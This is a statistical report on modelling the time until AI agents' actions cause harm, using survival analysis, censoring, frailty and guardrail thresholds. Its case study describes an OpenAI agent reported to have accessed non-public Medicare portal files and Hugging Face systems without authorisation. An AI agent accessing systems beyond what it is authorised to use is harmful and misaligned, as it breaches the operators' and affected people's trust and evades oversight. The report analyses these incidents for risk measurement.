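# Time-to-event modelling of delayed harm from AI actions

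## Delayed harm as a time-to-event problem

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event. It was first developed for deaths in medical studies and breakdowns of machines. Its particular difficulty is that analysts have to draw conclusions before the event has happened in every case, because some patients are still alive and some machines are still running when the study ends.

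AI systems that act in the world raise the same difficulty. An agent (an AI system that carries out tasks through software with little step-by-step direction) may merge code, send a message or change a setting today, and any damage may come next month or next year. In this report, an action is any single thing an agent does that could lead to harm, and its harm event is the first moment at which it has caused harm that meets a definition fixed in advance. We have to estimate the risk of a system's actions from records in which many outcomes are not yet known. Most methods for this come from medicine, reliability engineering and online advertising. So far, studies of AI systems have mostly measured the time to proxies for harm, such as later changes to AI-written code.

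### The Medicare portal case

On 24 September 2026, Australian time, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent had opened both public and non-public files, though Albanese believed at that stage that none contained personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). The access took place on 18 June, OpenAI learned of it in August, and the company told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

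Documents that a minister later released to parliament give more exact times. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports them in Australian Eastern Standard Time. The agent got into the portal between about 4 and 5 in the morning on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had written up the incident internally by 12 August. The email was sent at 2.42am on 10 September. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, found it the following afternoon during a daily check of the inbox, and on 15 September they confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.

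An analyst needs to distinguish four dates here: the action, the harm, the discovery and the report. If unauthorised access counts as the harm, the action and the harm happened within about an hour of each other. Discovery came at most 54 days later, and the report to the affected party came just under 83 days after the access. With other actions, the long delay can come before the harm. For example, a flaw in merged code can sit harmlessly for months until someone exploits it, and then be discovered the same day.

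Public incident records often lose these distinctions. The AI Incident Database's *government of australia* listing gives the case a single date, 18 June 2026, which is enough to count incidents per month but not to work out how long the harm or the discovery took. Even a published interval needs checking. The 84-day delay in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* runs from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email. Mixing time zones can shift the count by a day, which hardly matters over twelve weeks but would matter a good deal for harms that occur within hours.

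### Choosing the unit, the clock and the event

Before any modelling, the analyst has to decide what to follow, from when, and until what.

The analyst has to choose the unit first, because it sets the denominator of every probability. The university lecture notes *Survival Analysis* describe the standard setting, in which each unit can experience the event at most once. The choice of unit is not obvious for the events of 19 June. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data held by the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and then turned to the Medicare portal. There it ran commands, retrieved files and wrote files, according to the OpenAI statement reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The unit could be each command, the whole task run or the model. OpenAI's retrospective review spanned "billions of agent evaluation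 and training runs", as quoted by Information Age, so the probability of harm per run would be minute, whereas for the model as a whole the harm has already happened. If the unit is a single action and several actions jointly cause one harm, the analyst also needs a rule for assigning that harm, for example to the earliest action without which it would not have happened.

The clock has to start at a moment that every action has, including the harmless ones, so it can start when the system carries out the action but not at the first visible damage, which most actions never cause. The analyst also has to choose how to measure time. The worked example in *Survival Analysis* follows 917 characters in the fantasy novels *A Song of Ice and Fire*, most of whom are still alive at the end of the series, and measures time in chapters rather than in the years of the story. For an AI action the natural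 measure is days since the action, but a case can be made for others, such as the number of runs for code that runs once a quarter, since that code has had very few chances to go wrong in its first 60 days.

The Medicare case shows why the event needs a precise definition. A day after the disclosure, Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that the portal's own archived code had directed visitors to an address that required no login. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the reporter it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense. Days later, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI conceded that its models had accessed government sites "in ways they were not authorised to". These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a server can provide files without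 a password even if its operator never meant to publish them. But they lead to different records. If the event is "reads files that the operator has not published", the action caused harm within the hour. If it is "defeats an access control", whether harm occurred is open to argument. If it is "exposes a person's medical record", no harm has come to light.

The known facts about an incident can also change. In an email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By 29 September the company was listing credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*. An analyst who had chosen "exposes credentials" as the event would have had to change the record from no event to an event within three weeks. This is a legitimate correction of the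 data, whereas changing the definition after seeing the outcomes lets the analyst pick the one that gives the preferred answer.

A model of time to harm needs the date of harm, but the date that gets recorded is the date of discovery. OpenAI found the Medicare access because it reviewed earlier training and evaluation activity after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a US technology firm, in July. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that nothing at the Australian end had raised an alarm, and that Albanese said the investigation would also ask why government systems had missed the breach. The 54-day interval therefore depended on when an unrelated incident happened and how long the resulting review took. A model fitted to such intervals would predict when people check for harm, and its predictions would fail if the company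 moved to weekly audits, even if the agents' behaviour did not change.

Time to discovery is still worth modelling for someone who must decide how long to wait before treating an action as harmless. It cannot replace time to harm, because a harm is never discovered before it occurs. The probability that a harm has been discovered by time t is therefore at most the probability that it has occurred by then. On 19 July, thirty days after the access, a log of known harms would have shown no harm from the Medicare run.

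### The basic quantities

Let T be the time from an action to its harm event, with T infinite if the action never causes harm, and let C be the time from the action to the end of its observation. For each action, the analyst has Y, the smaller of T and C, and Δ, which is 1 if harm occurred during observation and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent changes a setting on 1 March and its operator watches the consequences until 30 April, 60 days later. The record is Y = 10, Δ = 1 if harm occurs on 11 March, and Y = 60, Δ = 0 if none occurs by 30 April.

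That last record is right-censored because the analyst knows only that T is greater than 60, which places the true value somewhere to the right of the last observation on a timeline. Δ distinguishes this lower limit from the 10 in the other record, which is an actual time to harm.

Four functions describe the distribution of T. The survival function S(t) = P(T > t) is the probability that an action has caused no harm by time t. It starts at 1 and can only fall or stay level. The cumulative probability of harm is F(t) = 1 − S(t), which is the number most people want. The hazard is the rate at which harm occurs at time t among actions that have caused none so far:

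h(t) = lim P(t ≤ T < t + δ | T ≥ t) / δ, as δ shrinks to 0.

The cumulative hazard H(t) is the integral of the hazard h(s) from s = 0 to s = t.

A short derivation ties them together when harm can come at any moment on a continuous scale. The probability of harm in a short interval after t is S(t) − S(t + δ). Dividing by S(t) restricts attention to the actions still without harm, and dividing by δ turns the result into a rate, so in the limit h(t) = −S′(t)/S(t). The right-hand side is the derivative of −log S(t). Integrating from 0 to t, and using S(0) = 1, gives H(t) = −log S(t), or

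S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

So an estimate of the hazard is enough to recover the whole survival curve, which is why most models in the field work with the hazard.

With a constant hazard of 0.005 per day, after 60 days H is 0.3, S is exp(−0.3) = 0.741, and the probability of harm is 25.9%. Multiplying the daily rate by 60 gives 30%, which is too high because it treats actions that have already caused harm as still at risk of causing a first harm. Over a year, multiplying gives an impossible 183%, while 1 − S gives 84%. A constant hazard is also memoryless, so an action that has gone 59 days without causing harm is as likely to cause harm tomorrow as one the agent carried out this morning. Real hazards can change over time. A faulty setting that fails under the first heavy load has a hazard that starts high and falls, while the hazard for a certificate due to expire in a year stays near zero and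 then jumps. Since some actions would never cause harm, S(t) may level off above zero.

### Ten actions, worked by hand

Suppose an operator has records of ten actions and wants to estimate the probability of harm within 60 days. One action caused harm on day 10 and another on day 40. The records of three others end on day 20 and show no harm up to then. The remaining five went the full 60 days without harm.

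The quickest calculation treats the three actions whose records end before day 60 as harmless, which gives two harms among ten actions, or 20%. Another common calculation drops those three because nobody knows whether they had caused harm by day 60, which gives two harms among seven, or 29%.

Analysts usually estimate S(t) from such records with a method that the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. The method uses conditional probability. To get through 60 days without harm, an action must get through day 10 and then, having done so, get through day 40. The analyst estimates the chance of getting through each of these days from the actions at risk, which are those still under observation and still without harm just before that day, and multiplies the estimates.

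| Day | Actions at risk just before | What happens | Factor | Estimate of S afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | one harm | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 9 | three records end | none | 0.90 |
| 40 | 6 | one harm | 5/6 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 5 | five records end | none | 0.75 |

The estimated probability of harm by day 60 is 1 − 0.75 = 25%. In general, if d of the n actions at risk cause harm on a given day, the factor for that day is 1 − d/n, and the estimate of S(t) is the product of the factors for all harm days up to t. The end of a record adds no factor, but it reduces n on later days.

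Counting open cases as harmless treats the three actions as if they were still under observation on day 40. The factor for that day becomes 8/9 instead of 5/6, and the estimated probability of no harm becomes 9/10 × 8/9 = 0.80. But nobody was watching those three on day 40, so a harm from one of them could not have been recorded. This error always lowers the estimated probability of harm or leaves it unchanged.

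Dropping the three short records doesn't change the factor for day 40, but it makes the factor for day 10 wrong. Ten actions were at risk on day 10 and one caused harm, so the factor should be 9/10. Without the three records it is 6/7, and the estimated probability of no harm becomes 6/7 × 5/6 = 0.71. Dropping the records discards the fact that those actions went 20 days without harm, and it also biases the estimate. An action that causes harm on day 10 is counted however short its observation would have been, whereas an action without harm is counted only if somebody watched it for the full 60 days. The estimated probability of harm is therefore too high.

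We also get 25% if we assume that the three actions nobody watched after day 20 caused harm at the same rate as the six comparable actions that were still being watched. One of those six caused harm by day 60, so each of the three had a one in six chance of doing so. That adds half a harm on average to the two observed, and two and a half harms among ten actions is 25%.

The closely related Nelson–Aalen estimator adds up d/n to estimate the cumulative hazard, H, and then calculates S = exp(−H). Here H is 1/10 + 1/6 = 0.267, which gives a probability of harm of 23.4%. The two estimates get closer as the number of actions at risk grows.

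A cruder error is to average the time to harm over only the actions that caused harm. In the example this gives 25 days, although five of the ten actions had already gone 60 days without causing harm. The tutorial *Survival and time-to-event* shows the same error on data from a US health survey, in which 8,366 of 56,253 participants died during follow-up. A regression model trained only on the deaths did passably on other people who had died, with an average error of 45 months. But when applied to the participants who were still alive at the end of follow-up, it predicted that 58.5% of them would already have died. People who die during a study are selected for dying early, so a model trained only on them has no examples of longer survival. A list of AI incidents has the same defect when used to estimate how soon harm occurs, because it omits the actions that caused no harm.

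### What the estimate rests on

The half-harm calculation assumes that the three unwatched actions are like the six that stayed in view. The general form of this assumption is independent censoring, which means that among actions with the same recorded features, the time when observation stops gives no information about when harm would have come. *Survival Analysis* states the assumption in terms of the hazard, which must be the same among the actions still at risk as it would be if observation never stopped for any action.

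The assumption is reasonable if the operator stopped observing all the actions on a fixed date and the three actions have short records only because they took place later than the others. Their short records then have nothing to do with their danger. Even so, the system must not have changed in the meantime, or its version must be among the recorded features. The assumption fails if somebody stopped observing an action because it looked risky.

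We cannot tell from the ten records alone which of these is the case. The true share would be 50% if all three unwatched actions caused harm between day 20 and day 60, and 20% if none did. The records are compatible with anything in that range, and only knowledge of why observation stopped can justify an answer near 25%.

With only ten actions, the estimate is also uncertain because of chance. Greenwood's formula, the usual approximation for the standard error of a Kaplan–Meier estimate, gives about 16 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish between 20%, 25% and 29%. With ten thousand actions in the same proportions, the standard error falls to half a percentage point. But more data of the same kind would not correct either mistake. Counting open cases as harmless would still give 20%, and dropping the short records would still give 29%.

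The ten records also do not support any estimate after day 60. Five actions were still without harm when their observation ended, and the curve stops there at 0.75. To estimate the probability of harm at 90 days, the operator would have to keep observing the actions or assume a shape for the hazard.

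## What a probability of harm means at different horizons

The 25% in the ten-action example is the probability of harm within 60 days. The same records give 10% within 30 days and no figure for 90 days. A statement such as "the probability of harm is 2%" is therefore incomplete without its horizon τ, the time after the action up to which the probability applies. Suppose an agent carries out a thousand actions today, each with a 2% probability of harm. The operator should expect about twenty harms by this time tomorrow if τ is one day, or over the next decade if τ is ten years.

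### Three probabilities for one action

As τ grows without limit, F(τ) approaches F(∞), the probability that the action ever causes harm, which is one minus the never-harm fraction. Neither figure is right for an action that has already gone some time without harm. If an action has caused none by time s, the probability that it will do so by a later time τ is

(F(τ) − F(s)) / S(s).

As in the definition of the hazard, the division leaves out the actions that have already caused harm.

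Suppose 30 of 1,000 actions eventually cause harm, 20 of them in the first 30 days and the other 10 later in the year. The probability of harm by day 30, F(30), is then 2%, and the probability that an action ever causes harm, F(∞), is 3%. An action that has caused no harm by day 30 has a 10 in 980 chance, or about 1%, of causing harm later.

The relevant probability depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to let the agent act needs F(τ), with τ long enough to cover the consequences they will have to answer for. Someone deciding on day 30 whether to stop monitoring needs the remaining risk, which in this example is lower than the original 2%. F(∞) matters when liability has no time limit, but it can't be measured directly from a finite record because it includes harm that occurs after the record ends.

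### When harm is a yes-or-no event

Some AI safety work defines harm as something that either happens or doesn't, without specifying when. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies guardrails, which reject an agent's proposed action if its probability of harm is above a threshold. Nobody knows the true probability, so the method takes many candidate theories of how the world behaves, weights each by how plausible the data make it, and finds the highest probability of harm that any sufficiently plausible theory gives. If the true theory is among the candidates and had some weight from the start, this figure is an upper bound on the true probability, at a confidence level the designer can choose.

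This method treats harm as a binary variable, H. In the paper's worked example, the probability of harm after an agent acts is the sum, over possible next states, of each state's probability times the probability that it is harmful. The implied horizon is therefore one step. When an agent merges flawed code, nothing has broken yet in the next state, so the action counts as harmless unless the definition of a harmful state includes unexploited flaws.

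This limit is specific to the example. Bengio and colleagues allow the probability of harm to be any function of the theory, the situation and the data, so H could stand for "T is at most 365 days". The method would then give an upper bound on F(365). But the theories would have to predict a year ahead, and the outcomes used to assess them would arrive up to a year late.

Their experiment shows how much the choice of horizon matters even when harm is immediate. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten options, each of which pays a random reward. If a reward exceeds a set level, the device explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise the episode lasts up to 25 steps. The guardrail checks every step, and H refers only to an explosion at that step. A version that "cheats" by using the true probabilities nearly eliminated explosions when its threshold was low enough, but explosions were frequent with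 a threshold of 10%. A footnote explains that if every action had a 10% probability of harm, the probability of an explosion during the episode would be 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%. To keep the risk over 25 steps to 10%, the threshold for each step would have to be 1 − 0.9^(1/25), or 0.42%.

The 25 steps are separate actions with immediate outcomes, whereas delayed harm involves a single action that can still cause harm long after it is taken. Both calculations multiply the probabilities of getting through each successive step or period, as the Kaplan–Meier estimate does.

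The guardrails without access to the true probabilities rejected almost every action when the set of plausible theories was wide. When the set was narrow, they usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true probability of harm was 50%.

### Converting from one horizon to another

Suppose an evaluator gives a probability of harm p at horizon τ1, and the operator wants it at a longer horizon τ2. If the hazard is constant at h, then S(t) = exp(−ht). The evaluator's figure means that exp(−hτ1) = 1 − p. Raising both sides to the power τ2/τ1 gives exp(−hτ2) = (1 − p)^(τ2/τ1), and so

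F(τ2) = 1 − (1 − p)^(τ2/τ1).

If the probability of harm within 30 days is 2% and the hazard is constant, the probability of harm within 365 days is 1 − 0.98^(365/30), or 21.8%.

The original 2% is not evidence that the hazard is constant. The Weibull model, which is standard in reliability engineering, lets the hazard change over time by adding one parameter. Its cumulative hazard is H(t) = (t/a)^k, where a sets the time scale and k is the shape. The hazard is h(t) = (k/a)(t/a)^(k−1), which falls over time if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1.

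Converting a 30-day probability of harm to a 365-day one doesn't require the scale a, because the cumulative hazard satisfies H(365) = H(30) × (365/30)^k. A 2% probability at 30 days gives H(30) = −log 0.98 = 0.0202. The multiplier (365/30)^k is 3.49 when the shape k is 0.5 and 148 when k is 2.

Alternatively, perhaps only 3% of actions can ever cause harm, and the delay among those is exponential with rate r. Then F(t) = 0.03 × (1 − exp(−rt)). For F(30) to be 2%, two thirds of the harmful actions must have caused harm by day 30, so exp(−30r) = 1/3. By day 365, the share of harmful actions that have yet to cause harm is (1/3)^12.17, less than two in a million, so F is almost exactly 3%.

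| Assumption | Working for day 365 | F(365) | Risk from day 30 to day 60 if harmless so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 3% can cause harm, exponential delay | 0.03 × (1 − (1/3)^12.17) | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| Weibull, shape 0.5 | 1 − exp(−0.0202 × 3.49) | 6.8% | 0.8% |
| Constant hazard | 1 − exp(−0.0202 × 12.17) | 21.8% | 2.0% |
| Weibull, shape 2 | 1 − exp(−0.0202 × 148) | 95.0% | 5.9% |

All four models agree exactly at day 30, so distinguishing them takes longer observation, not more data on the 30-day total. If 10,000 actions have produced 200 harms by day 30, the four models predict about 67, 82, 196 and 576 harms among the remaining 9,800 in the following month. Those counts would easily distinguish a constant or rising hazard from a falling one. They would not reliably separate 67 from 82, because chance alone moves such counts by eight or nine in either direction. The predictions of those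 two models still differ by a factor of more than two at one year.

The models disagree even more about eventual harm. F(∞) is 3% in the first model and 100% in the other three, whose Weibull cumulative hazards grow without limit. With a shape of 0.5, the cumulative hazard grows so slowly that it would take about 97 years for half the actions to cause harm. An estimate of eventual harm from two months of records therefore depends mostly on the choice of model.

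### Compounding risks that change

The constant-hazard formula uses the same probability for every period, but using a separate probability for each period avoids any assumption about the shape of the hazard. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the probabilities of harm in successive periods, each given that the action has caused no harm before that period, then S at the end of the last period is (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)… and F is one minus that product.

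In software security, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System publishes a daily estimate, for each known vulnerability, of the probability that someone will observe attackers exploiting it within the next 30 days. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), a white paper from the US standards institute NIST, combines these scores in the way just described to estimate the probability that exploitation has already been observed. One of its examples is a WordPress plugin flaw published on 2 May 2023. The flaw's score started at 0.00, peaked at 0.16 in January 2024 and then hovered around 0.05, but by 12 December 2024 the combined probability was 0.70.

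The constant-hazard formula would have done badly here. Over the same 591 days, it gives 97% from the peak score but less than 10% from the first score, which must have been below 0.005 to round to 0.00. Nobody could have calculated the 0.70 in May 2023, because it uses twenty scores that EPSS issued over the following year and a half.

Mell and Spring note that the scores of old vulnerabilities have to fall towards zero, or the combined probability would eventually rise to 1 for all of them. The Weibull models, in which the probability of eventual harm is 100%, have the same problem. Mell and Spring also state that the error of their estimates is unknown, because the data on actual exploitation needed to test them are not public.

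A second version of the formula divides each 30-day score by 30 to get a daily probability, which is slightly too low if the hazard is constant. For a score of 16%, thirty daily chances of 0.16/30 compound to only 14.8%. The exact daily probability is 1 − 0.84^(1/30). The gap is small here and negligible for scores of a few per cent.

### Why a pooled hazard falls

The hazard across a group of actions can fall over time even when no individual action becomes safer. In the earlier example, 30 of the 1,000 actions can cause harm. Suppose each of those 30 has a constant hazard of 0.0366 per day and the other 970 have a hazard of zero. An analyst who cannot tell the two kinds apart sees only the pooled hazard, which is the average over the actions that have not yet caused harm. This is 0.0011 per day at the start. By day 30, twenty dangerous actions have caused harm, ten remain among 980, and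 the pooled hazard is 0.00037. By day 90, about one remains among 971, and the pooled hazard is 0.00004.

Statisticians use the term "frailty" for unrecorded differences in risk between actions. The dangerous actions tend to cause harm early and leave the pool, so the actions that remain are increasingly the safe ones.

The pooled hazard also falls when risk varies continuously across actions, rather than dividing them into two distinct groups. Suppose each action has its own constant hazard, and these hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean c. Averaging exp(−ht) over that distribution gives S(t) = 1/(1 + ct) and a pooled hazard of c/(1 + ct), which falls steadily. How much this affects conversion between horizons depends on how concentrated the risk is. With this milder variation in hazard, a 2% probability of harm at 30 days becomes 19.9% at a year, close to the 21.8% under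 a constant pooled hazard, because most of the riskier actions have still not caused harm by then. When 3% of actions carry all the risk, the one-year probability is 3%.

The reason the pooled hazard falls doesn't affect a forecast about new actions from the same mixture, because F(t) is the same either way. The reason does matter when someone bases a decision on the fall. Suppose a code change has run for 90 days without harm and a team wants to copy it to another system. If the pooled hazard fell because of frailty, the change is probably one of the safe ones, and the copy should be safe too. If it fell because every change goes through a fragile period after installation, the copy will have to go through that period as well. Frailty also distorts comparisons between systems whose actions carry different levels of risk.

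### The dispute over AI agents' task failures

Researchers have argued about this ambiguity for AI agents, where the event is failure at a task rather than harm. The data come from METR, a research organisation that gives agents tasks of various lengths, mostly in software, and measures a task's length by the time a human needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

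Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard of failing for each minute a task would take a human. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human one day would succeed a quarter of the time on tasks that take two days. Ord suggested that the hazard is constant because a task is a chain of subtasks and the agent rarely recovers from failing one.

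If the hazard is constant, the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be log 0.8 / log 0.5 = 0.32 of its 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered the difference within the noise and found that exponential curves fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curves, though he did not compare them formally. He also pointed out in a footnote that if tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, the pooled hazard would fall even with a constant hazard on each task. With the exponential distribution of hazards from the previous example, S(t) = 1/(1 + ct) reaches 80% at ct = 0.25 and 50% at ct = 1, a ratio of exactly 0.25.

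Ord changed his mind in February 2026. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape parameter below 1 for every AI model. The values clustered around 0.6, against about 0.37 for humans. Ord was persuaded because every value was below 1 by a statistically significant margin. The better fit alone did not persuade him, since a model with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler one. He concluded that the hazard declines as a task goes on, and that agents do worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a half-life model would predict.

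He also warned about extrapolation. METR's log-logistic curve, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/b)^β), where b is the 50% horizon and β the slope, fitted slightly better than the Weibull, and the two curves agree where there are data. But for users who need high reliability, the choice of curve matters, because the Weibull puts the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time at a twentieth of the log-logistic figure.

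Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that no such curve can show that the hazard falls within a task. Each task in METR's data has one length, so a success curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones. Its shape therefore reflects both how the hazard changes during a task and how tasks differ. Zhao models both by giving each task a Weibull cumulative hazard with shape k, multiplied by a frailty that varies between tasks. Any k equal to or above β can produce the same log-logistic curve, so a curve with β = 0.8 is compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. A fitted Weibull shape likewise sets only a lower limit on k. In a simulation where every task had a constant hazard but difficulty varied strongly, the fitted shape was 0.53, about as low as the values that had convinced Ord.

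### What repeated runs add

Running the same task several times provides the missing information, under some assumptions. For a task with frailty Z, the probability of success is exp(−Z(t/a)^k). If two runs are independent given the task, the probability that both succeed is the square of this, exp(−2Z(t/a)^k). The cumulative hazard doubles, which has the same effect as making the task 2^(1/k) times longer. The curve for two successes at length t therefore equals the curve for one success at length 2^(1/k)t. The multiplier 2^(1/k) is 2 for a constant hazard, larger for a falling hazard and smaller for a rising one.

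Suppose the single-run curve is 1/(1 + t/60), with t in minutes, so that the agent succeeds on half of all 60-minute tasks. If the hazard is constant within each task, two runs of the same task both succeed on a third of 60-minute tasks. If it rises with k = 2, both succeed on 41%. To produce the same overall curve, a steeper rise within tasks requires larger differences between tasks, which make two runs of the same task more likely to have the same outcome.

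Zhao applied this to METR's two public releases of individual runs, covering 170 and 228 tasks, and estimated 1/k, which is above one if the hazard falls and below one if it rises. No model's 95% interval was entirely above one in any of the main analyses. They therefore provide no evidence that the hazard falls, but Zhao states that they do not rule it out.

In the first release, the five strongest models, those with a horizon of at least 100 minutes, all had intervals entirely below one when Zhao paired only runs from different batches. The estimate for GPT-5, for example, was 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, who found that the 50% horizon for succeeding four times out of four was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for a single run. A constant hazard in Zhao's model would make it four times shorter. That analysis uses the same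 data, so it is not independent confirmation.

There are several reasons to treat the evidence for rising hazards as provisional:

- Two runs may agree because they shared a technical fault or because the model behaves almost identically each time. Such correlation makes the hazard appear to rise. Pairing runs from different batches removes only the correlation within a batch, and Zhao's test for it had little power.
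- The method assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, that the choice of tasks to rerun does not upset this, and that the overall curve is log-logistic. The data cannot verify these conditions.
- In the second release only three of the five models that allowed a cross-batch estimate had intervals below one. When Zhao kept only tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people, the interval was below one for none of the ten strongest models, even with all pairs of runs.
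- Zhao did not correct for the large number of intervals.

Even if k is above 1, its meaning is unclear. It describes a hazard within a task only if a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. Otherwise, it may mean that tasks get harder for the agent faster than they get longer for a human. Researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to tell which explanation is right. Zhao's negative point is much more secure than the positive one, because it only requires showing that different hazards can produce the same curve.

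*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does follow individual runs over time. It puts models in a simulated waiting test of about twenty minutes and records when they give in and eat. GPT-4o-mini had a low and nearly flat hazard. For Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, the hazard was concentrated in the first two or three minutes. Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small-2505 had an early peak and a second rise from minute 14. Frailty, meaning differences in risk between runs, could explain a fall after an early peak. It cannot explain a late rise, because a mixture of constant or falling hazards never has a rising hazard. If the late rise is not noise, the hazard must have increased within at least some runs.

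### From task failure to harm

None of these studies measures harm, and their numbers do not transfer to it. Zhao quotes a range of 0.6 to 0.9 from Hamilton for the fitted shape parameters of leading models. With those values, a 2% probability of harm within 30 days would become 9% to 17% within a year. But there is no reason to expect a flaw in merged code to cause harm over calendar days in the same pattern as an agent makes mistakes over minutes of human work.

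The identification problem also applies to harm records, but in a milder form. Harm records follow the same action from its first day, so an action that has caused no harm by day 365 had also caused none by day 30, and the analyst doesn't have to assume that a short task resembles the start of a long one. With enough follow-up and independent censoring, the analyst can tell directly from the records whether the pooled hazard falls, but not whether it falls because individual actions become safer or because the dangerous ones have already caused harm and left the pool.

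If the same code change runs on many separate servers, the copies could help in much the way repeated runs do. They share the change's frailty, and the dates of harm on different servers would give more information than METR's data, which record only whether each run succeeded at a single length. But the outcomes on different servers have to be independent given the change. If an attacker publishes an exploit and hits every server in the same week, the outcomes will agree because of the attack rather than because of differences between changes. In Zhao's method, such agreement biases the estimate towards a rising hazard.

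## How harm records come to be biased before any model is fitted

The calculations so far assumed that every action was recorded from the day the agent carried it out, so the only gap was at the end, when observation could stop before harm occurred. Many real records also have gaps at the beginning. An operator may group actions by something that happened a week later, start logging when some actions are already a month old, or learn of an action only because it caused harm. In each case, whether an action is recorded or which group it is put in depends on its time to harm.

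### Counting the days before a review

Suppose 1,000 actions each have the same constant hazard and a 10% probability of causing harm by day 30. The operator randomly selects half for human review on day 7. The reviewer changes nothing, so both halves carry the same risk.

By day 7, about 12 of the 500 selected actions have caused harm, and the reviewer never gets to them. The other 488 get the label "reviewed", and 38 of them (7.8%) cause harm by day 30. The "unreviewed" group contains the 12 early harms and the 500 actions that the operator did not select, 50 of which cause harm, so it has 62 harms among 512 actions (12.1%). The review therefore appears to cut the risk by more than a third, even though it has no effect.

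Epidemiologists call the reviewed group's first seven days "immortal time", because an action that caused harm in those days could not have entered the group. In *Immortal time bias in pharmaco-epidemiology*, Suissa (2008) traces the discovery of the bias to 1970s studies of heart transplants. Patients had to live long enough to receive a heart, which made transplants look more effective than they were.

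Suissa's *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* (2012) describes a more recent case. A Canadian study followed 22,620 patients after they left hospital with chronic lung disease. The 11,481 who filled a prescription for an inhaled steroid within 90 days counted as users, and the study found that they had a 29% lower hazard of death than non-users. But a patient who first filled a prescription on day 80 must have survived until then, whereas one who died in the first week without filling a prescription counted as a non-user. The study adjusted for other differences between the patients, but that does not remove this bias.

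*Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* attributes the bias to a mismatch between when follow-up starts (day 0 in the example) and when the group is decided (day 7). The analyst can fix this by letting group membership change over time, so that all 1,000 actions start as unreviewed and those that reach the day 7 review without causing harm then move to the reviewed group. Alternatively, the analyst can use what epidemiologists call a landmark analysis, which starts the clock on day 7 for every action and leaves out the 24 that have already caused harm.

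| Method | Reviewed | Unreviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Final label, counted from day 0 | 38 of 488 (7.8%) | 62 of 512 (12.1%) |
| Membership changes on day 7 | 3.5 harms per 1,000 action-days | 3.5 harms per 1,000 action-days |
| Everyone starts on day 7 | 38 of 488 (7.8%) | 38 of 488 (7.8%) |

An action-day is one day of observing one action that has not yet caused harm. Both repairs correctly show no effect. The landmark analysis discards all information from the first week, and if reviews took place on different days, an action reviewed on day 12 would have to stay in the unreviewed group.

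*The hazard of using the Poisson model to cope with immortal time* points out a weakness in letting membership change. Comparing plain rates, as Poisson regression often does, assumes that the hazard is constant. In the mixture from the previous section, however, 3% of actions carry all the risk and the pooled hazard falls. The action-days before any review include every action's first week, when the hazard is highest, so the useless review appears to lower the rate of harm by 20%. The analyst can avoid this by comparing only actions of the same age, which Cox regression, the most widely used regression model for hazards, does automatically.

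### Actions older than the log

Suppose an operator starts logging an agent's changes to settings on 1 June. The operator logs the 100 settings the agent changes that day, along with those it changed 30 days earlier that have caused no harm yet. The agent changed 100 settings on that earlier day too, but 20 have already caused harm that nobody recorded, so only 80 go into the log. The operator then follows each logged change until it is 60 days old.

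Suppose the true risk that a change causes harm is 20% in its first 30 days and, if it has caused none by then, 10% in the next 30. The probability of harm by day 60 is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. The log will contain 20 harms from the 100 new changes in their first 30 days, 8 more from the same changes in their next 30, and 8 from the 80 older changes. That is 36 harms among 180 actions, or 20%.

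The figure is too low because it treats the 80 older changes as if they had been at risk of a recorded harm during their first 30 days. If one of them had caused harm then, it would not be in the log. The fix is to add each action to the risk set only from the age at which its observation began. If L is that age, the actions at risk at age t are those with L < t ≤ Y.

| Age | Harms | At risk if all count from day 0 | At risk, corrected | Corrected factor |
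|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 0 to 30 | 20 | 180 | 100 | 0.80 |
| Days 30 to 60 | 16 | 160 | 160 | 0.90 |

The rest of the Kaplan–Meier calculation is unchanged. Multiplying the corrected factors gives 0.72, and so the right answer of 28%.

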